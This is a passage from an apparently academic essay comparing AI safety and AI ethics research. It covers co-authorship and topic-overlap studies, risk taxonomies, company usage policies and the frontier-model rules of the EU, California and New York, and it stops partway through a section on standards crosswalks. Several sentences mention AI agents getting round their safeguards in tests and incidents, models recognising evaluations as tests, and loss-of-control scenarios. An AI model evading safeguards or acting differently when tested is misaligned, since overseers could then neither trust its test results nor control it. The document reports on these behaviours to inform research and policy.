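Shared funders and teachers are normal in a young science. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the early work in molecular biology, and one of its officers, Warren Weaver, helped name the field. Scientists still accept the structure of DNA, because laboratories with many other funders have since confirmed it. On this view, AI safety's dependence on a few donors is a reason to seek independent confirmation of its findings, not to dismiss them.

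The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 is a partial test of how much funding matters. The fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for many projects in the safety community, and it closed when his exchange went bankrupt. The community's ideas gained a good deal of influence the following year, which would be surprising if they had depended on his money. But other donors remained, and ChatGPT had made AI a subject of general interest, so this shows only that the ideas could survive the loss of one donor.

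People with opposed interests also agree. The Chinese and Western scientists who proposed red lines for AI in Beijing in 2024 live under governments that compete over the technology, and their red lines would bind both sides. Funding from a donor in California doesn't easily explain why scientists in Beijing accepted them, and neither does national interest, since each side would gain most if only the other held back.

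Even so, these scientists are less independent of one another than their different nationalities suggest. Andrew Yao earned his doctorates in the United States and taught at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin spent years at Microsoft. DiMaggio and Powell would expect people with such similar careers to think alike. National bias is an unlikely explanation for their agreement, but a shared professional outlook could still explain it.

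### How far the agreement meets Miller's conditions

Safety researchers meet the calibration condition fairly well on narrow questions, such as whether a model has found a loophole in a test. Safety and ethics researchers taken together do not, because they use "alignment" and "safety" in different senses and lack common standards of evidence. *What Is AI Safety?* finds tension even over which research belongs to the field. On evidence, two developers could each call an agent safe using benchmarks that rank the same models in different orders. Miller would require the two groups to agree about what a test result means, but not about longtermism.

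Laboratory tests and incidents outside the laboratory both support the claim that AI agents sometimes get round their safeguards, and many kinds of evidence show that people use AI for fraud and sexual deepfakes. The claim that AI could permanently escape human control depends more on theoretical arguments and on tests that models can often recognise as tests. The people who run those tests also read each other's work, and some used to work for the same employer, so a dozen similar results may count as only a few independent ones.

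The agreement meets the condition of social diversity less evenly than it meets the others. The people who agree come from rival countries, competing companies, governments and universities. But a single foundation provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and hardly any of the Singapore contributors came from organisations that focus on the social harms of existing AI. The UN panel draws on a wider range of people, although Bengio helps lead both the panel and the Singapore effort.

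## Do the two research literatures study the same problems?

Researchers' publications show what they spend their time on, not just what they are willing to endorse in joint statements. Three large studies of safety and ethics papers have come out since December 2025, and their results seem to conflict. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers from the two communities seldom write papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two literatures share many topics and may be growing more alike. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro found that safety research has grown enormously but has hardly addressed racial harm.

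These results can all be true, because people can work on the same topic without working together. But each result depends heavily on what the researchers counted as "safety", which differed between studies.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to check whether each one was about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

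They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They scored authors the same way, using all of an author's papers, and dropped anyone with just one paper. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

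About half of the authors who published repeatedly had used terms from both lists. Fewer may have worked seriously in both fields, because the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", which could easily turn up in a paper on fairness.

Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the tendency to work with people in one's own group. They found that 83.1% of the links connected authors from the same community.

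### How much of the 83.1% is chance

Some links would fall within a community even if researchers picked their co-authors at random. If a share pᵢ of authors has label i, the chance that two random authors have the same label is

expected homophily = Σ pᵢ²

With three labels, the chance that two randomly chosen authors share a label is 0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51², or about 38%. If we leave out the mixed authors, the rest are 55% safety and 45% ethics, and the chance rises to about 51%. The observed figure is therefore more than twice the chance level if the mixed authors were counted, and about 1.6 times the chance level if they were not.

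Roytburg and Miller don't explain this, but their other figures show which baseline applies. They report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, or 2.77 safety–safety links for every link between the communities. For ethics researchers, the figure was 68.2%, or 2.14 ethics–ethics links for every link between the communities. So 4.91 of every 5.91 links were within a community, or 83.1%. This fits their figures exactly, leaving no links for a third group, so the right baseline is about 51%.

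A pure safety author has written only papers with no ethics terms, and a pure ethics author has written only papers with no safety terms, so the two can't have written a paper together. If Roytburg and Miller had dropped the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%. They must have sorted authors by some other rule, perhaps by assigning each mixed author to the field whose terms that author used more. Under their own definitions, they can't be right to describe the 83.1% as links between authors "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics.

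Part of the gap between 51% and 83.1% may also come from the method, because Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by their papers and then used the same papers to link them. In a hypothetical field, everyone writes three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and nobody cares what their co-authors specialise in. If each author is labelled by the majority of their papers, two people who have written one paper together will have the same label 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, because the shared paper counts towards both labels. The study's two checks, which shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random, don't correct for this.

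Researchers in each community probably prefer to work with each other, but less strongly than the 83.1% figure implies. The figure also pools all six years, so it can't show whether the two communities came to work together more or less over that time.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network linking papers that had an author in common, and it looks much less divided. Homophily was 71.2%. Only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper were with another safety paper, and more than half were with ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of authors who bridge the fields. That may be right, since one prolific person can link dozens of papers, but the result is odd for a literature they call "densely insular".

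### How many steps apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between pairs of researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who have a co-author in common but have never written together are two steps apart. These are the shares of pairs who can reach each other:

| Steps allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
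| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the community labels had been assigned at random, about 21.5% of pairs from different communities would have been within five steps of each other, so the actual 16.9% is a real shortfall. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to each other, which suggests that the ethics community is scattered. Within seven steps, the figure for pairs from different communities was only one percentage point below the average for pairs from the same community, and the difference was not statistically significant.

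The claim that contact depends on a few individuals is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Prolific authors link almost everyone in a network like this, however it is divided into two groups.

They also call the connection fragile because the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero once they removed 100 authors, but it also fell to zero in both of their randomised networks. After they removed 200 authors, the share running through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired links. These figures don't support their statement that the real network decays far faster than the random ones.

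Links within safety research also seem to depend on a few well-connected people. In the post *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that frontier laboratories were surprisingly insular and that a small group of people with several affiliations connected the network. They were still asking readers to check the data, but the finding suggests that dependence on a few intermediaries may not be specific to the divide between safety and ethics.

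### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the subject matter of papers, which is hard to infer from co-authorship. Their ethics sample was all 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT up to July 2025. Their 1,780 safety papers included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

They drew up a list of risks for each field, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and similar lists of remedies. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper and gave it up to three categories from the combined lists. The fields overlapped where a paper from one fitted a category from the other. They highlight seven shared risks, though the fields usually approach them from different directions:

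| Shared risk | Typical concern in ethics | Typical concern in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | People affected by a decision get no useful explanation | Developers can't monitor or control the model's behaviour |
| Badly specified systems | People and machines misunderstand each other | The system's requirements or abilities are wrongly described |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Tests miss unfair outcomes | Tests miss misuse or uncontrollable abilities |
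| Weak governance | Nobody is liable for harm | Systems are not robust throughout their working life |
| Undisclosed training data | Stolen, illegal or abusive material | Memorised data and poor generalisation |
| Data that change over time | A fair system becomes unfair | An accurate system becomes inaccurate |
| Malicious use | Immoral commands and, more recently, jailbreaking | Jailbreaking and poisoned training data |

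The two literatures overlap closely on some problems. If a hospital's patients change and its diagnostic model gets worse, a safety researcher might measure the loss of accuracy, and an ethics researcher might use the same data to measure which patients it harms most. The literatures overlap less closely on governance, since a law that settles who pays for an accident may do little to make the system reliable.

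Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also highlight five areas where the two fields share remedies: learning people's values and preferences, resisting attacks and misuse, studying the mathematical foundations of AI, improving how people and AI interact, and explaining what models do. They find the first the most striking. Ethics researchers have devised ways to elicit diverse values, while safety researchers train models on human demonstrations and feedback. Both groups need to know what people want and decide what to do when people want different things.

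Other methods rarely appear in both literatures. Participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design it, are almost entirely absent from the safety papers. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, appears only in safety papers, as does most work on models' internal circuits. But the boundaries are blurry. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning, which removes the influence of some training data from a model, as exclusive to safety, but later describe it as an interest of both fields and cite a paper from AIES.

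A shared category also doesn't show how much work each field puts into it. The ethics category for jailbreaking and cyberattacks appeared only 7 times in the annotations, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. How often papers drew on the other field's list of categories is a better measure. Among papers that otherwise ignored the other field, 17% of the categories for ethics papers and 28% of those for safety papers came from the other field's list. That is a substantial minority, and more than one would guess from how rarely the two communities discuss each other.

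### Whether the texts are growing more alike

The lists of shared risks don't show change over time. For that, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared each safety paper with each ethics paper from the same year using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors. A similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The average similarity rose over time, mainly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper.

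This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that the literatures have converged, since it compares them at several dates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh discuss it only in a cautious paragraph of their supplement, and warn that researchers who use AI to polish their writing may be making all scientific prose more alike. The two fields may also resemble each other because researchers in both now write about chatbots. Papers on jailbreaking and on racist stereotypes will have similar abstracts if both begin by introducing large language models, even though they address different problems.

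Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could also have missed some overlap because they left out general machine learning and language processing conferences. Silva finds that 66% of the ethics papers at ten major conferences appeared at these general ones. At two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy. Such technical work probably looks more like safety research than the average FAccT paper does.

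### Four ways of handling the divide

Two papers can address the same problem without acknowledging each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore also asked how papers treat the other side. They had a language model read the full texts and score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how far it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Counting 3 or 4 as high gives four combinations, which they name as follows:

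| Name | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalised coexistence, a paper might call both bias and jailbreaking safety problems without considering what ethics researchers say about bias. In critical bridging, researchers state the disagreements openly and look for work the two fields can do together. In radical confrontation, they reject the other field's account of the problem, for example by arguing that people who worry about AI escaping control assume abilities that existing systems often lack, or that such worries distract from present harm.

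Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. This fits Häggström's impression that the hostility came mostly from the ethics side, but there were only about 26 confrontational ethics papers in seven and a half years. The public quarrel of 2023 evidently had little effect on the research literature.

The figure of 95.4% disengaged papers makes the divide look worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scoring puts any paper that doesn't discuss the other field in this group, whether or not the omission was deliberate. Someone writing about a faster way to find biased records in a database has no particular reason to bring up AI takeover, just as most papers on heart disease don't discuss cancer.

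The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement was only fair to moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found them convincing, which makes the final agreement less independent.

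The few papers that engage with the other field mostly do so on questions of values. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discussed moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A bridging paper might use a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to address the ethical question of whose preferences matter. Confrontational papers express doubt that developers can combine conflicting values into one target. None of the 91 papers in these two groups covered the safety field's methods for resisting adversarial attacks, whereas 20% of the disengaged papers did.

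Papers that engaged with the other field were also more likely to mention discrimination as a risk than to offer a way to reduce it. Half of the confrontational papers and 47% of the bridging papers dealt with discrimination, exclusion or toxic language, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But 18% to 25% of papers in the three smaller groups worked on fairness methods, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. The individual differences are not statistically significant, though they all go in the same direction. Researchers seem to find it easier to agree that something is a harm than to adopt the other field's methods for reducing it.

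Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found more agreement when a second language model coded the positions of these 163 papers on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 codings, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with qualifications and 1.4% contested it. Nobody checked these codings against a person's judgement, and people who dislike the other field's whole approach may not write about it. Still, about three-quarters of the papers from each field questioned or discussed what tests of AI can establish, which would be a natural subject for joint work.

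### What the growth of safety research left out

Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Most of the rise came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025.

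Research on race didn't spread as safety research did. Race-focused papers rose from 17 to 69 but stayed at 5–7% of ethics research every year. More than half of them appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers and 3% of safety papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

This is partly because Silva counted most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so safety papers were bound to mention race less. A count of vocabulary avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a paper was classified. Of 254 race-focused papers, only 3 described the harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that safety measures can hurt people used the language of ethics. Several of these found that toxic-language filters or alignment training worked badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African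 American English.

The methods of the two fields also differ a good deal. These are the shares of papers that used each kind of method or evidence:

| Method or evidence | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on the model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies with people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
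| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers are much more likely than safety researchers to study people, but most researchers in both fields don't. Two-thirds of ethics papers rely at least partly on automated scores, as do nearly all safety papers. The fields differ more in what they describe as being at stake. 78% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts.

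The safety papers don't fit the common picture of their field either. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of them, and only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deceptive models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Silva finds this surprising in a field that makes its public case by warning of catastrophe. The count excluded preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, so 1.3% is probably too low for the field as a whole. But the conference papers give little support to critics who say that safety researchers work mainly on speculative disasters.

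Silva also re-sorted the papers from Roytburg and Miller. Silva agreed with them on 81% of the ethics papers but counted only 27% of their safety papers as safety. Another 31% went into a separate class for reliability and explanation, and 32% into general machine learning. Many of the "safety researchers" in the co-authorship study may therefore be people who make image classifiers more robust and have no connection with the community that worries about losing control of AI. Their distance from ethics researchers is weak evidence about the quarrel between the two communities.

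### How topics can draw closer while authors stay apart

Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot to block abusive language. A safety researcher measures how much abuse gets through, while an ethics researcher measures how often the filter blocks harmless messages in African American English. Each finding is relevant to the other researcher, but the two may have different co-authors, go to different conferences and never read each other's papers. Their work would then look closely related in a comparison of texts, even though they would be far apart in a co-authorship network.

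Much of the similarity could have arisen because chatbots became important to everyone at about the same time and both fields turned to them. Silva finds that safety papers shifted in those years from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. The two fields would then have converged on problems in response to a common change in technology, which wouldn't show that either community had persuaded the other.

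Practical obstacles can also keep people apart when they agree. Experts interviewed by Bo and colleagues thought that safety and ethics researchers had compatible goals but different methods. One said that technical researchers and specialists in how people use AI had trouble finding each other. Some valued the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI but felt that it still leaned towards safety, because safety groups had more money and a stronger presence. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study there, note that even its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggest joint tracks requiring technical and social scientists to write together, and shared tests that check both whether a model resists jailbreaking and whether it treats groups fairly.

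Citations would help show whether researchers learn from people they don't work with. Roytburg and Miller decided against using them because citations are noisy and show only passive influence, and they acknowledge that their study could therefore miss exchanges of ideas. Citations also have a direction, so they could show whether safety papers moved towards ethics by drawing on ethics research or did so independently.

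Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked whether papers refer to the other field at all, which is the closest thing to citation data so far. They found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never do, and that most of the others mention it only in passing. Safety researchers therefore seem to pay somewhat more attention to ethics than ethics researchers pay to safety, which fits the direction of the change in the texts. But these figures combine all the years in the period, so they don't show a trend.

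A better test would track the share of references in safety papers that go to ethics research each year. If that share had risen from, say, 3% in 2020 to 10% in 2025, the growth of ethics research could not easily explain it, because ethics has kept a fairly steady share of conference papers. Someone would still have to read a sample of the citations. For example, the pause letter's citation of "Stochastic Parrots" would have counted as contact between the two communities, even though the paper's authors rejected the letter.

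## Do risk lists, standards and laws name the same risks and remedies?

Risk lists, technical standards and laws are closer to practice than research papers, because companies use them to decide what to test and regulators to decide whom to fine. They are also easier to compare, since anyone can check which harms and remedies each text names.

### What 74 risk lists have in common

Academics, companies and governments have written dozens of risk taxonomies, or organised lists of the harms AI may cause. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which its creators at MIT and elsewhere last updated in March 2026, merges 74 of them. It sorts their 1,725 entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains:

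| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair treatment, abusive content |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaked personal data, hacked AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False answers, loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Propaganda, weapons, fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Emotional dependence, loss of autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Job losses, concentrated power, carbon emissions |
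| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals, unreliable systems |

The average list covers about two-thirds of the domains but only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual lists cover from 1 to 20 subdomains. The lists agree more when risks are grouped under broad headings, as was also the case in the reviews of ethical principles.

More than three-quarters of the documents cover AI system safety, and more than three-quarters cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. But these domains are too broad to show whether a document includes the concerns of both safety and ethics researchers. The safety domain includes ordinary unreliability, so a document that mentions only medical software failing on unfamiliar patients would count. The socioeconomic domain includes races between AI developers, which worry safety researchers at least as much as ethics researchers.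 Two documents could also cover both domains without sharing a subdomain.

If two lists each contained eight of the 24 subdomains, picked at random, they would share about 2.7 on average (8 × 8/24). Real lists probably share more, because some risks appear much more often than others. Only 7% of documents cover the risks of many AI systems interacting, and only 3% cover the welfare of AI systems themselves. An omission doesn't always mean disagreement, since someone listing the risks of chatbots has no particular reason to include robots.

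The lists have not become much more complete. When MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced the first version of the repository in 2024, it said that even the most thorough list missed about 30% of the risks. The average list covered 34% of the 23 subdomains used then, which is also about eight. The repository has since grown from 43 lists to 74 and the average has barely changed, so the newer lists must cover roughly as much as the older ones. The average doesn't show whether the lists cover the same subdomains, so they may still have converged on the same eight.

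Sorting the entries does help when the same word has different meanings. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance. Counting rules also matter. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares reports by US state committees with the repository, counts a statement that there is a risk of data leaking but not a statement that data privacy is important, so a committee that cares a great deal about privacy could still score nothing for it.

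The repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so someone who thinks extinction is the most urgent danger and someone who lists it only for completeness would contribute the same entry.

Government documents have different gaps from the researchers' lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, had a language model rate how well about 1,000 governance documents, mostly from the US federal government, covered the same subdomains. Security flaws, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency were among the best covered. Concentrated power, environmental harm and the devaluation of human work were among the least covered. "Governance failure" also scored highly, but the initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the language model misinterpreted that category.

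In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, standards and other instruments by hand on how well they deal with 29 risks, from 0 for ignoring a risk to 3 for including both measures against it and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and economic and social risks scored close to zero. These are one person's judgements, but they fit the language model's ratings. Researchers' taxonomies now routinely include concentrated power, which Gebru and colleagues accused the 2023 pause letter of ignoring, but regulations still rarely address it.

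### Company policies and government rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared what companies forbid their users to do with what governments regulate, based on a line-by-line reading of 16 policies from nine AI developers and of eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China. It identified 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 categories, then into 16 broader ones, then into 4.

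With risks divided into 45 categories, each government covered between 20 and 23 of them. The paper reports that all three shared seven, but it lists ten, including discrimination, privacy violations, automated decisions and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Even ten is at most half of the categories each government covered.

Taken together, company policies were broader than the government rules, but the companies agreed more on categories than on specific risks. Harassment was one of the most widely covered categories, yet no company covered more than six of its 11 specific risks, which include bullying, threats and publishing someone's private details. Government rules covered more than company policies in one category. A 2023 order by President Biden warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights or worsen their jobs, which no company's policy mentioned.

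Governments also name more risks than they act on. The EU's data protection law and AI Act together mention 23 of the categories, but the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven. Most of the rest appear in its recitals, the non-binding introductory passages that explain a law's aims.

The closest match was in China, where DeepSeek and Baidu covered more than 90% of the categories in the country's rules for generative AI, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of legal pressure would predict. The exceptions were advice in regulated industries, such as medicine, and unsafe autonomous operation. The companies' terms instead make users bear the risks of relying on the service. Some categories in the rules, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship, so a longer list of forbidden uses doesn't necessarily mean a safer product.

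The comparison left out frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies deal with catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether companies and governments agree about those risks. It also no longer includes the American document, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That order contained the sample's only government rule on disempowering workers.

### Three sets of rules for the most capable models

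The EU, California and New York have since adopted rules specifically for frontier models. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to meet them. One part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Meta refused to sign the code and Elon Musk's xAI signed only this chapter, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

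California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁵ operations (presumed to qualify) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help with a weapon | Same as California |
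| Cyberattacks | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Same as California |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades its developer's or user's control | Same as California |
| Other triggers | Manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers | Acts without human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them | Same as California |
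| Size of a catastrophe | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California |
| Main duties | Safety framework, model tests, report to the EU's AI Office before release | Published safety framework, published report on each new model | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
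| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The main duties in the two state laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The experts who led drafting of the EU chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the Act's computing threshold.

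All three sets of rules name weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They agree much more closely than the 74 risk lists do, including on fears that critics called speculative in 2023. But "cyberattacks" means different things in Europe and America. The EU code covers a model that makes it easier for criminals to attack a power grid. The American definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover a gang that closely directed its AI throughout. The EU code also lists manipulation, which has no equivalent in either state law.

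The single-incident requirement also excludes some large harms. If criminals used a model to steal $100 from each of 20 million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might well treat the thefts as millions of separate incidents.

The figures in the American laws define how severe a catastrophe must be, but not how likely. Both laws cover any "foreseeable and material risk" of one, but neither gives a probability at which the risk becomes material or a release becomes unacceptable. They set no such threshold for a developer that estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 60 people, or for one that estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance for its own model. Instead, both laws require each large developer to explain how it sets its own thresholds.

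The EU code also leaves the choice to the company, but sets more conditions. For each of the four risks in the table, a company must define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must add a safety margin, in case its tests missed something or users get round its safeguards, and justify the result to the AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. Under the state laws, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the laws don't specify when a framework must forbid a release.

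Regulators would struggle to set a common threshold now because there is no agreed way to measure these risks. The EU's Joint Research Centre says safety benchmarks, including those for the code's four risks, are still in development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found that company thresholds differ even in which risks they cover.

Reporting deadlines vary more than definitions. California and New York both give developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other critical incidents, New York's deadline is 12 days shorter. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives the European limits as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company operating in all three places might have to report the same event by three different deadlines.

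### How New York came to match California

The match between the two state laws is one of the clearest cases of convergence in AI policy, because earlier drafts show where each state started. New York's original bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. A draft of California's SB 53 also used a threshold of more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. California then lowered it to 50.

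Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version closely tracks California's law. The bill containing the amendments, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

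Two legislatures now use the same threshold of 50, but New York copied it, so its adoption is not independent evidence that 50 is a good choice. Using the same threshold does have practical benefits, because a developer can write one safety framework for both states and has less reason to claim that conflicting laws make compliance impossible.

The amendments extended New York's law to smaller disasters by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50, but they also weakened it. They removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. In California, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53. Both states considered tighter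 restrictions but ended up with laws that mainly require companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risks.

No federal equivalent existed when New York finished its law. President Trump had signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. Both states prepared for a federal incident-reporting system by allowing their officials to let developers follow federal reporting rules instead, provided these are at least roughly as strict.

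### Separate laws for discrimination

The rules for frontier models leave out most of what AI ethics researchers study. For example, if a model unfairly rejected a million job applicants, that would not count as a catastrophe under California's or New York's definition, because nobody would die and no property would be damaged.

The EU code gives these concerns a minor place. Companies must consider risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democracy when they list the dangers their model might pose, but the only risks they must always assess are the four in the table. Any other risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. Biased hiring software would probably fail the first condition, because a fairly simple program can discriminate. An earlier draft always required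 companies to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, but the drafters later moved it to the list of examples to consider.

Governments deal with discrimination in other rules. The AI Act sets separate requirements for high-risk systems, including those for choosing staff and assessing borrowers. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Lawmakers have therefore responded to both safety and ethics researchers, but mostly with different rules for different products.

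This is better evidence that safety and ethics remain separate projects than that they share an agenda. The division may still be sensible. An auditor can check hiring software by comparing how it treats men and women, but that comparison would not show whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious. However, the division can leave both projects without a remedy for harms that a general-purpose model causes in everyday use. For example, a chatbot that gives worse medical advice in some languages might not count as a high-risk system, and the harm it causes might not count as a catastrophe.

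### What standards add

A law usually states what a company has to achieve, while a standard describes how to do it. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify the ways a system could cause harm), measure (assess those risks) and manage (decide which risks to reduce first).

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to control its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI work and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

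The European standards will have more legal force. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, regulators must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the AI Act it covers. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and the standards will influence what counts as accurate in practice.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which cover frontier models, both require a large developer to describe how its safety framework incorporates national and international standards. This gives companies a reason to adopt the same procedures even if they disagree about the dangers.

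But shared procedures can have the same problem as shared principles. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 remedies from 13 documents and found the field fragmented and its terms inconsistent. The documents used "risk management" and "red teaming" for different actions by different people. One standard's red teaming might be an afternoon of employees trying to provoke a chatbot, while another's might be months of attacks by outside specialists.

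### Following risk assessment through a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. NIST has published several, including one with Singapore's government that matches NIST's framework to AI Verify, a testing framework. Crosswalks save companies from doing the same work twice, and they can look like proof that the standards agree.

Nearly every AI standard and law asks for a risk assessment. This is how the requirement appears in five of them:

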